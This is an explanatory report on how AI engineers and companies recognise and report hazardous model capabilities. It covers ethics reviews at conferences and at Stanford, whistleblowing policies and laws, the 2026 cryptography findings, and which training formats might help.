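In March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on a book he had co-written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the talk. Only eight were faculty or academic researchers, so the study provides little evidence about AI engineers, but it still clearly illustrates how volunteers differ from everyone else.

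Before the talk, the median attendee put the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The gap may partly reflect differences between the surveys, since the Harvard question asked people to assume that AI development would go largely unimpeded and came more than two years later. But attendees had also chosen to come to a talk about a book with that title, so they may already have been more worried than most researchers.

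Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. A survey taken only afterwards would have made the talk look much more persuasive than it was. The average estimate of the risk rose by about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer as before. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous.

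Estimates changed most among people who had heard only a little about the subject, by an average of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. But only 16 of the 89 people had previously heard little or nothing, so those most likely to change their minds were a small part of the audience. Voluntary AI courses probably have the same problem. An optional company workshop on hazardous capabilities may mostly attract engineers who already think about them.

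### Careers after AI safety courses

AI safety courses and fellowships often try to bring people into the field, so their organisers have good reason to count how many participants later work in it. MATS, which pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors, has reported that most of the alumni who answered its surveys went on to work in AI safety. A new job is a change in behaviour and is easier to check than an opinion, but the share of alumni with such jobs can greatly overstate what the course achieved.

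People who apply to an AI safety fellowship usually want to work on AI safety already, and the organisers choose the applicants who seem most likely to succeed. Alumni who have found a job in the field may also be more willing to answer a follow-up survey than those who have given up.

Take an invented fellowship with 100 alumni, of whom 60 answer a survey and 48 of those work in AI safety. The organisers can truthfully report that 80% of respondents do. If only 12 of the 40 who didn't answer work in the field, the true share of alumni is 60%. And if 45 of the 100 would have found such work without the fellowship, its real effect is:

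60% − 45% = 15 percentage points

That could still be an excellent result, especially if the 15 people do important work. The fellowship may also have helped the other 45 start sooner or do better research, which a count of jobs would not measure.

The 45 is the difficult number to find. Rejected applicants are a better comparison than the general public, but they may have been weaker candidates. A fellowship with too many good applicants could fill its last places by lottery each year and follow both the winners and the losers. After a few years, the difference between the two groups would give a fair estimate of the fellowship's effect on borderline applicants, though perhaps not on the strongest ones.

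Even a reliable figure for career outcomes would not measure how people handle hazards. The fellowship counts an engineer who leaves a company to study AI safety as a success, but the company may have lost the person most likely to notice a dangerous model.

### Watching engineers handle a hazard

None of these evaluations observed engineers deciding what to do about a hazardous capability. The Toronto students described ethical situations at work, and Gates's interviewees said whether they had taken action, but nobody observed what either group did or checked whether it was the right response. The drug company's scientists did examine a hazardous capability in their own model, but nobody had measured how they worked beforehand.

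Most of the evidence also comes from universities. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. They warn that commercial secrecy could make it harder to hear from researchers as companies come to dominate the field. An outside evaluator can test students fairly easily, but would need a company's permission to see how its engineers respond when a model turns out to be dangerous.

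## Impact statements, project reviews and reporting channels in AI

Some conferences, universities and lawmakers have introduced procedures that make AI researchers consider harm or give them a way to report it. The most useful records of how researchers responded come from one machine learning conference and Stanford University. AI companies' written policies are much easier to find than evidence that people use them.

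### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to add a statement of broader impact to their papers, covering the good and the harm their work might do. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements in a dataset. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) used a sample of 300 to study how specific and how certain NeurIPS authors were about consequences, which included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. Some NeurIPS authors also recommended ways to reduce harm.

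These analyses show what authors were willing to write, but not whether writing it changed anything. An author could add a thoughtful paragraph about surveillance the night before the deadline and submit an otherwise identical paper. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, point out that conferences enforce such requirements only at the end of a project, after researchers have chosen their data and built their models.

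Authors may also have had little reason to dwell on harms in a paper they wanted the conference to accept. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, see a similar problem with research funders, whose criteria tend to cover only benefits to the public. NeurIPS, by contrast, did ask about negative consequences.

The compulsory statement lasted a year. In 2021, NeurIPS moved to a checklist for authors and adopted ethics guidelines. Under those guidelines, it accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one. A reviewer's ethical concern could now affect whether a paper was accepted, so authors had a stronger reason to respond to it.

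### What authors changed after an ethics flag

ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, publishes its reviews and rejected submissions, so outsiders can check whether authors acted on an ethical concern. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, searched 47,893 submissions and found that reviewers had flagged 2,498 of them, about 5%, for ethics review. Biology journals flagged a far smaller share of papers for dual-use concerns, but the ICLR flags also cover matters such as consent and discrimination.

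Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of 446 of these and compared them with the submitted versions.

| What authors changed in response to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 |
| Procedures, such as consent or data access | 14 |
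| Methods, such as data or evaluations | 5 |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 |

Authors had changed the research itself in only 76 papers, or 17%. Some removed information that identified people, and others added safety evaluations or restricted access to their data.

The true effect could be larger, because authors who abandoned a project after a flag would have left no later version to find. If 10% of the 1,411 untraced papers, or about 141, were abandoned for that reason, then 217 of 587 projects, or 37%, would have changed or stopped. The effect could also be smaller, because authors may have made some of the 76 changes for other reasons, and Nishi and colleagues had no comparison group of similar unflagged papers.

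Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then withdrew the concessions after the paper was rejected. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so an author could reasonably hope that the next conference's reviewers would miss it. They recommend that authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review ethics before researchers have finished the work.

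### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review starts early, when researchers apply for funding. Applicants for certain AI grants must describe the risks their project poses to society and how its design will reduce them. At least two academics from different fields then comment on each proposal the funder wants to support. Researchers receive the money only once the review is complete.

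The organisers added the question about design after early applicants named risks and then argued that those risks were unlikely. In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for further responses on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those who did not have to respond further would repeat it only if required.

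In interviews with 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change, six expected the review to shape projects that were still at an early stage, and five saw no effect on their design. The other said the panel's comments might have made a difference if the team had not already collected its data. Depending on how many of the six early projects later changed, the total would be between four and ten of the 16, or 25% to 63%.

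One engineering team said it had considered rebuilding its whole project around privacy, and another researcher reported changing how a project dealt with privacy and dual use. These self-reports are better evidence of changed conduct than a general statement that the review was influential. However, Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the review, did not measure what participants thought or did beforehand, and a few participants said they had applied partly because of the review.

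Knowing they would face a panel seems to have helped. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology because it didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. Almost none of the interviewees had been through a structured ethics review like this before.

The Stanford records also give a rough measure of how well researchers spot potential misuse of their own work. Researchers raised a dual-use risk themselves in 10 of the 35 small proposals, and the panel raised one in another set of eight. The coders counted a panel's concern only if the researchers had not already mentioned it, so the two groups should not overlap. If so, researchers noticed the risk in 10 of 18 cases, or 56%. The panel can make mistakes, and "dual use" here included surveillance by authoritarian governments as well as weapons. Even so, this comes closer to testing recognition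 than a survey asking researchers whether they worry about misuse.

By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. Reviewers and researchers identified a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of the institute's projects. That figure includes risks that reviewers found, so it doesn't prove that researchers had become better at noticing misuse. More of the projects may also have involved generative AI, and the form had begun to prompt applicants with common concerns.

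The prompts helped in at least one case. A team planning an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals were toxic read the examples on the form and realised that someone could use the tool to design poisons. The drug company's scientists had overlooked much the same risk for years.

The Stanford team promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted stronger measures, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and found the existing guidance inadequate. They then voluntarily returned to the panel, and the review's staff began developing a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. The form had helped the researchers recognise the hazard, but they needed expert advice to decide what to do about it.

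Another team's response was less substantial. The team acknowledged that authoritarian states might use its satellite-image models for surveillance, but argued that such states already had the resources to build their own. The panel replied that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, but still let the project proceed without asking the team to respond.

### How developers release biological AI models

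This problem is especially difficult for developers of biological AI models. A chatbot can be trained to refuse a request for help with a weapon, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that a model trained on DNA or protein sequences cannot detect its user's intent and cannot refuse. Most protection therefore has to come from outside the model. Developers can leave dangerous pathogen sequences out of the training data, limit access, or keep the model on their own servers and monitor its use.

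*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that some developers have tried to remove sensitive data from their training sets before releasing a model, including data that would help with work on viruses. But the data still exists elsewhere. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, someone else may be able to train it further on the missing sequences. The paper therefore proposes categories of especially dangerous data and stricter controls on access to them, so that safety does not depend on each developer's judgement.

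A public register of released biological models could list each model, the data its developers excluded and whether anyone can download it. This would show what share of models have any safeguard, which kind they have, and whether developers who exclude dangerous data are typical or unusually careful.

Developers of general language models differ in how reliably they make their models refuse dangerous questions. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on such questions in biology, and the models that met its standard for refusals most and least often were over 90 percentage points apart. A few refused almost every dangerous question, but most gave a substantive answer to at least some. So many developers have not made their models refuse reliably, even where the models can.

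### Reporting policies at AI companies

Engineers who notice a hazard at their company need someone to report it to. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, reports in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that in October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. OpenAI (2026) announced a revised version in January 2026, expanded from three pages to 13.

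The new version lists "AI safety concerns" as a separate category, with examples such as unsafe model outputs and gaps in adversarial testing. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two working days and give an update within 30 days. AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made. However, the policy gives no information about whether OpenAI monitors how well the system works, and does not commit the company to publishing figures on the system's use.

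Anthropic has also published a policy, which covers breaches of its own safety commitments. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs. Their staff may still have other ways to raise concerns. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Google's code of conduct sets out ways for employees to do so and forbids retaliation. But outsiders can't easily compare an unpublished policy with OpenAI's. The Information reported that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies.

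Outsiders also can't tell from a policy how many employees have read it, trust it or would know when to use it. AIWI advises staff to ask whether their company requires training on reporting and takes it seriously. Such training could still leave out hazardous capabilities, so an engineer might know how to submit a report but not how to tell that a model had become dangerously good at virology. To judge whether a company prepares its engineers for this, an outsider would need to know what its courses cover, who attends and how they do on realistic cases.

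*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had at some point withheld a concern in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares in the company. The 82% is weak evidence of silence about hazards, because the question also covered concerns about accuracy and capability. It would include someone who once kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim but reported every safety problem they saw.

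AIWI has also collected 22 cases of people who raised concerns at AI and technology companies, six named and 16 anonymous. AIWI found that in most cases the person raised the concern internally first and usually went outside the company only after that failed. This suggests these employees were willing to use internal channels. But a concern that a company resolves quietly is much less likely to become public, so the collection can't show how often internal reporting works.

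### What the laws and the European code require

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the European Union has a voluntary code. All three deal with reporting, though in different ways.

| Rules | Status | Reporting by staff | Reporting by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
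| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Summaries of the law conflict | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Companies should tell staff about whistleblower protection and respond to reports | Companies should track and report incidents |

California's rules on internal reporting are the most detailed. According to the text on FindLaw, a large developer must update an anonymous whistleblower every month on its investigation and share reports with its directors every quarter. It must also tell the relevant employees about their rights, either through a permanently displayed notice or in writing each year with a signed or other acknowledgement. The employee provisions require a notice rather than a course, so a record of acknowledgements would show that employees received the notice, but not that they could recognise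 a hazardous capability.

The law also requires employees to make difficult judgements. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the special protection for reporting a catastrophic risk covers only staff responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, and it is unclear who counts. The risk must be of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer worried that a model could help someone make a toxin may have no idea whether the toxin would harm that many people.

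The relevant employees can use the internal channel if they report in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for their belief. An employee who reports honestly but on weak evidence could therefore have no claim under this law if the company punishes them. The law does not protect contractors, who often test models for dangerous capabilities.

Reporting a broken rule is simpler. Any employee is protected when telling the authorities that a company has broken the law, which can include failing to follow its own published safety framework. If the framework requires a test for dangerous biological capabilities and a manager skips it, an engineer can report the missing test without estimating how many people the model might harm. Training could therefore teach engineers what their company has promised to do.

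New York's law will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, according to Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Sources disagree on whether the law protects employees who report safety concerns. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version left out whistleblower protections, while AI Law Wiki lists such protections. In either case, companies have a reason to train their staff, because they can hardly report an incident within 72 hours unless staff recognise it and pass it on quickly.

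The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the European code for general-purpose AI models, comes closest to addressing whether people use a reporting channel. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to promote a healthy risk culture. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, in practice this includes having internal channels that staff use and responding appropriately to what they report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that companies should periodically tell employees about whistleblower protection and let them challenge decisions.

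A company could meet California's requirement for a channel even if nobody sent a report. Under the European code, an unused channel would at least raise a question about the company's culture. But the code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying EU law. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing that law for general-purpose models in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

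### The cryptography findings of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI provided a rare public example of how companies handle a hazardous result. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and began strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

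In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The company published these results because they posed no current danger to users and withheld others that might, much as the botulinum researchers published their papers without the genetic sequence.

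The December case is good evidence that AI companies can recognise a hazardous result, report it to an authority and limit its spread, but it is weaker evidence about awareness training. The researchers were testing what the models could do in cryptography, so they were looking for this kind of result, and any cryptographer would understand why a break in widely used encryption is dangerous. An engineer whose improvements to a model's general reasoning also make it better at designing toxins would find it much harder to notice the danger.

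People outside the companies and the government cannot check much of Anthropic and OpenAI's account of the encryption flaws. The companies said they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they are withholding the exact discovery dates. The government's notices of 2 December differed in tone. Three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat in a joint notice, while the National Security Agency separately described a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

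California's law might not have protected an employee who thought a company was being careless with such findings. LawAI explains that the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not attacks that a person directs. The definition would probably exclude an attack by a criminal using a published weakness. The employee might have had to show instead that the company had broken its own safety framework or another law.

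### Resignations and dismissals

Some safety staff left AI companies in 2026 with their concerns unresolved. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

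These resignations are evidence that internal discussion did not satisfy two well-informed people. They don't show that a reporting channel failed, because it isn't clear whether either man used one. A channel also suits some concerns better than others, since a compliance team can investigate whether someone skipped a safety test but can't decide whether the company should be building more powerful models at all.

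These people were also already aware of the risks. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. A course telling them that AI can be hazardous would be pointless. A way to get a decision reconsidered, or a clear explanation of why managers had rejected their advice, might help them more.

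Staff may also worry about what happened to others. In early autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an outside group investigating an incident at the company. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. One said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes.

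This account comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece Koch wrote with two other advocates. Koch helps lead AIWI, so he is not a neutral observer, and the public evidence doesn't settle who was right. Companies have good reason to control sensitive information, as the cryptography findings show. But if employees can't tell legitimate contact with an evaluator from misconduct, the cautious choice is to say nothing.

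Money can have the same effect. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Few biologists risk that much by reporting a worrying experiment, so a course that persuades a biologist to speak up may not persuade an engineer with most of their savings in company shares.

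## Which formats could change how machine learning engineers handle hazardous capabilities

Nobody seems to have observed how trained engineers handle a hazardous capability at work, so any comparison of formats has to rely on studies of other people doing other tasks. A hypothetical case helps show where those studies apply.

An engineer at an AI company is checking a model three days before its release. The model scores far higher than the previous one on one safety test, which suggests an unexpected hazardous capability. The test could be faulty, the score could be a fluke, or the model could be dangerous. She isn't a specialist in the subject, and her manager is waiting for the paperwork.

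When a test score points to a hazardous capability, the engineer who sees it has to recognise that it matters and resist explaining it away. She then has to tell someone who can delay the release, and that person has to get the result checked and act on it. If each of these four steps succeeds 70% of the time once the step before it has, all four succeed in only 24% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A course on recognising hazards that raised the first step to 95% would bring this to 33%. Raising all four steps to 85% would bring it to 52%, which is a reason to combine formats that work on different steps.

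| Format | What it could change in the example | Likeliest failure | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly online module | She knows the company has a rule about unexpected results | She clicked through it months ago | Evidence from phishing studies that it changes little |
| Lecture | She has heard of a similar case | She doesn't connect the story with a number on her screen | Mostly inference |
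| Team discussion led by a respected engineer | She mentions the score to colleagues | The leader tells her such scores are usually noise | Evidence on how people see their team, inference on what they do |
| Practice on realistic cases with feedback | She reports the score before she is sure about it | The practice cases are too obvious | Evidence from ethics tests, inference for work |
| Review built into decisions | Somebody examines the score even if she says nothing | Reviewers wave it through to meet the date | Evidence from university projects, inference for companies |
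| Extra training for reviewers and team leads | The person she tells takes her seriously and asks good questions | The skill fades | Evidence of small gains for reviewers and better ones for supervisors |
| Rehearsal of reporting | She knows whom to call and has done it before | She fears punishment, or the recipient has no power | Mostly inference |

A company that could adopt only one of these formats should probably build review into its release decisions, because that can work even if the engineer says nothing. Case practice and rehearsal look like the best additions, and a yearly module is the weakest choice on its own. This ranking is also an inference, because no study has compared all seven.

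### Yearly modules and lectures

A company can easily put every engineer through a yearly online module, but they may learn very little from it. In the phishing trial by Ho and colleagues, employees who had recently taken the annual course did no better than the rest. That comparison wasn't randomised, but if the course had a strong effect that faded, recent trainees should have done at least somewhat better. In earlier experiments that Ho and colleagues review, quiz scores rose after security training but returned to their old level within four or five months. In one, the gain disappeared within a month. An engineer who took the module in January may have forgotten all of it by the time she needs it in September.

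The same paper describes a later experiment by Daniele Lain's team, in which employees who received phishing training did no better than others who had only received emails warning them of the consequences of failing again. The reminder may therefore account for most of the training's effect. A company could send everyone on a release team a two-line message a week before launch, naming the person to tell about unexpected results. Applying a phishing result to hazardous capabilities is a leap, but the message would take almost no effort to send and would arrive when the engineer needs it.

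Staff can still learn from a module what the company has promised to do and where to report a problem, but completion rates are a poor measure of whether they did. In *Biosecurity & Bioethics Education Resource*, Olsen and Lee (2025) observe that some American trainees do only the minimum that compulsory biosafety teaching requires. Engineers with a deadline will probably do the same.

A good lecturer can hold people's attention better than a web page can, so the engineer might remember a talk about the drug company whose model proposed thousands of toxic molecules. But she might not connect it to her own situation, because people are bad at applying a lesson to a problem that looks different. The scientists in that story were looking for toxicity, whereas she has come across one unusual number among hundreds.

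Olsen and Lee's plan for a single class period allows ten minutes to read a short fictional case, 30 to 35 minutes to discuss questions about it, and a few minutes to consider what researchers could do in their own work. In one case, a flu researcher called Ariana has trained a model to predict which strains will spread, and worries that publishing it could help someone design a worse virus. This is a good exercise in deciding what to do about a known risk, but it gives no practice in noticing one because Ariana has already identified the risk.

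### Team discussion led by a respected engineer

The best evidence for team discussion comes from a trial in university laboratories. *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics*, by Plemmons, Baranski and colleagues, covered 184 members of 34 laboratories. Randomly chosen laboratories held two discussions, one of 90 minutes and one of an hour, on authorship and data management, and each group talked about one of its own projects. In a survey of all members four and a half months later, those in the trained laboratories were more likely than members of the other laboratories to say that discussion had changed their views on ethics. They also found conversation in the laboratory more respectful and were more likely to know of an authorship policy. The training made no detectable difference to whether they reported having a data management policy.

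All these results are self-reported. In a follow-up study, *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*, Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026) acknowledge that the trial had not tested whether better discussion changed research practice. In the new study, they held one discussion of about 90 minutes in each of 19 laboratories and asked for the laboratory's written data management plan before and after. Members said they understood their plan better and felt more committed to it, but the laboratories had not written new plans. If engineers respond similarly, discussion would make the engineer in the example more comfortable about raising the score but would not change the release procedure.

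Both studies relied on volunteers. About 7% of the laboratories approached for the trial took part and finished it, and for the follow-up the university emailed 968 laboratory heads and recruited 19. A company that made the sessions compulsory might find its teams less receptive than these volunteers.

In the trial, a graduate student from each laboratory helped lead the discussion so that the head of the laboratory would not dominate it. Evidently Cochrane, a blog about systematic reviews, similarly explains that colleagues who improve doctors' compliance with guidelines are influential because they are technically competent and easy to talk to, not because they hold a management post. The best person to lead the discussion in an AI team may therefore be the engineer whom others ask for help with difficult bugs, provided that this person doesn't approve releases or write performance reviews.

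Such a person can also do harm. If he says over lunch that strange scores are nearly always faults in the test, his colleagues will believe him and may stop mentioning such scores. The organisers should at least find out what he thinks before asking him to lead.

Short discussions in ordinary team meetings may also help. *Research integrity in practice* collected reflections from researchers who had regularly discussed ethical dilemmas this way. Participants felt more alert to such problems, but only one described a concrete change in research practice, which was to conduct fewer interviews.

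### Practice on realistic cases

Among formats that aim to improve judgement, practice has the strongest evidence. In the pooled studies of research ethics courses, having participants work out what to do themselves worked better than detached analysis, though the evidence for adding feedback was weaker.

For an AI company, the cases should look like ordinary work. An engineer at her desk would see a page of test results and a message from her manager asking whether the release is on track. She would have ten minutes to write down what she would do next. Only a minority of the pages would contain a hazard. A specialist would then explain what each result meant. Barchi and colleagues used a similar format in Botswana, emailing participants one case a week for six weeks and giving individual comments on their answers.

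The most useful habit to practise is probably reporting a suspected hazard before confirming it. A conscientious engineer may want to rerun the test, look for a bug and read about the subject before she tells anyone, by which time the model has been released. A case study can show her that a two-sentence message to the right person on the first day is more useful than a thorough analysis three days later.

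The case should also include resistance, such as a senior colleague who is sure the test is broken. The anaesthesiologists' workshop on speaking up made no significant difference, so a single session may well fail here too. Repeated sessions might help, though that is a guess for this skill.

Case studies about how to respond to a surprising result should stay useful longer than those about particular capabilities, which will go out of date quickly because new models can do things that last year's course did not cover.

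### Review built into decisions

Review doesn't depend on anyone remembering a course. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' safety policies include timetables for testing models and conditions under which they would halt deployment or development. A company with such a policy could require a named person to confirm on the release form that every score is below an agreed limit, or to explain why it isn't. The engineer's high score would then stop the release unless someone decided to go ahead.

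Stanford's experience suggests that reviewing projects before funding them can change the research. But Stanford's panel controlled the grants and eventually approved every project, while a reviewer at a company may have to tell an executive that a launch will be late.

Reviews at different stages catch different problems. The language researchers surveyed by Kaffee and colleagues mostly thought about misuse when choosing an idea and writing up the work, and less after submitting a paper, but Kaffee and colleagues point out that the harm is often easier to see once the product exists. In a review before training, a team can't find a capability that emerges during training. It can decide which tests to run and what score would delay the release, before anyone has a finished model to defend. If the team agreed on that score months earlier, an engineer whose model reaches it doesn't have to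 argue that the result is worrying.

Review before release may also come too late. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping their most capable future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Staff may already have used a model for weeks, with access to the company's own code, before anyone starts the release form. Companies could therefore require a first review before employees use a model widely.

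### Extra training for reviewers and team leads

Training peer reviewers improves their work only slightly. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, planted nine major errors in each of several test papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Before training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 errors on average and untrained ones 2.7. The trained reviewers still missed nearly two-thirds of the errors, and according to ASAPbio, a scientific publishing non-profit, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

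A structured form may help more than a course. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that junior researchers who were trained and used an online tool were better at spotting incomplete reports of clinical trials than the journals' usual process. That comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training. But Cochrane found that emailing reviewers to remind them of a checklist did little or nothing, so requiring an answer to each question, as the tool did, may matter. Reviewers in AI could use a form that asks for each test's score, the previous model's score and the reason for any large difference. Checking whether a report is complete is much easier than judging whether a capability is dangerous, so the form should also name a specialist to ask.

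Team leads need different help, because the engineer will probably raise a concern with her lead first. If he replies "Can we still ship on Friday?", she may drop the matter. In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) describe a randomised field study of such everyday remarks. They asked seven to nine workers per supervisor what the supervisor had recently said to them, and gave supervisors in one group two individual feedback sessions on how well they combined safety with productivity. In slides from a later talk, Zohar (2016) concludes that a leadership workshop followed by feedback can improve safety performance.

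*Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* supports the emphasis on supervisors. In a field experiment with 520 health care employees, safety behaviour scores were higher in the group that received the programme than in the comparison group, and highest among employees whose supervisors backed it. An AI company could easily copy the programme's feedback by asking engineers whether their lead had mentioned safety in their last conversation about a release, or only the release date. Workplace supervisors often deal with familiar dangers such as noise, whereas an AI lead may not understand the test that worries an engineer, but it would be enough for the lead to pass the concern on.

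### Rehearsing a report

In a rehearsal, the engineer would send a practice message to the person who handles unexpected hazards, and that person would reply as if it were real. No study of rehearsal by itself supports this format. The argument for it is based on the Australian hospitals where reports rose after education, easier reporting and feedback were introduced together. The company may also learn from a rehearsal that nobody covers for the recipient during holidays, or that replies take four days.

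Who receives a concern matters as much as practice in raising it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy under which staff can anonymously tell a "Responsible Scaling Officer" that the company may have broken its own safety rules. The policy also promises that complaints about that officer can go to the board. The assessors gave Anthropic 90% for encouraging people to speak up but 50% for its wider risk culture, noting that the policy covered cybersecurity training and could say more about anything broader. An engineer who sees an unexpected test score might reasonably think this channel isn't meant for her, because the score doesn't break a rule.

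OpenAI staff can report concerns anonymously by phone or online at any hour, without going through a manager. OpenAI's *Raising concerns policy* announcement says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle possible breaches of law or policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objects that the legal team has a conflict of interest because it would also have to defend the company. The best recipient for the engineer's problem would be someone who understands the tests and can pause a release. Lawyers could still receive complaints about misconduct.

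Most people seem willing to raise concerns with their employer first. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cites data from the US financial regulator's reward programme, in which three-quarters of those who received awards had first raised the matter internally. Seeing whistleblowers face retaliation can put others off. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that between 57% and 67% of a sample of well-known whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Half had first reported internally, but over 80% eventually went outside the organisation. Because these cases were famous, the figures probably overstate the danger of an ordinary report.

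Beri and Baker suggest compulsory training to make people aware of a future government reporting office and build their trust in it. Trust is harder to build than awareness, because a practice session will not persuade people that reporting is safe if they have seen a colleague lose a job after raising a concern.

### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

Several differences between the two fields affect which training is worth paying for. Nobody has measured their effects, so the conclusions here are inferences.

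Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and the developer can't recall them. Scientific papers can't be recalled either, but their readers still need the hands-on skill that Marris and colleagues emphasise, while a copied model keeps most of its abilities. Someone using the model to make a biological weapon would still need laboratory skills. A report of a hazardous capability that arrives a week after release is still useful if the company keeps the model on its own servers, because it can restrict access, but it comes too late if the company has published the weights. Developers that publish weights therefore have the most reason to practise early reporting and to insist on review before release.

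Biologists work in thousands of laboratories, and few of the biologists Greene and colleagues surveyed had any training on misuse. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so they could train all their relevant staff within months. But an engineer who falls out with one of these companies has few others to work for, so reporting a concern is riskier for her than for most biologists.

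Biologists usually show their work to outside reviewers, who may notice what the authors missed. An AI company can finish a model without outside review, and may be under intense commercial pressure. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The companies dispute this. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

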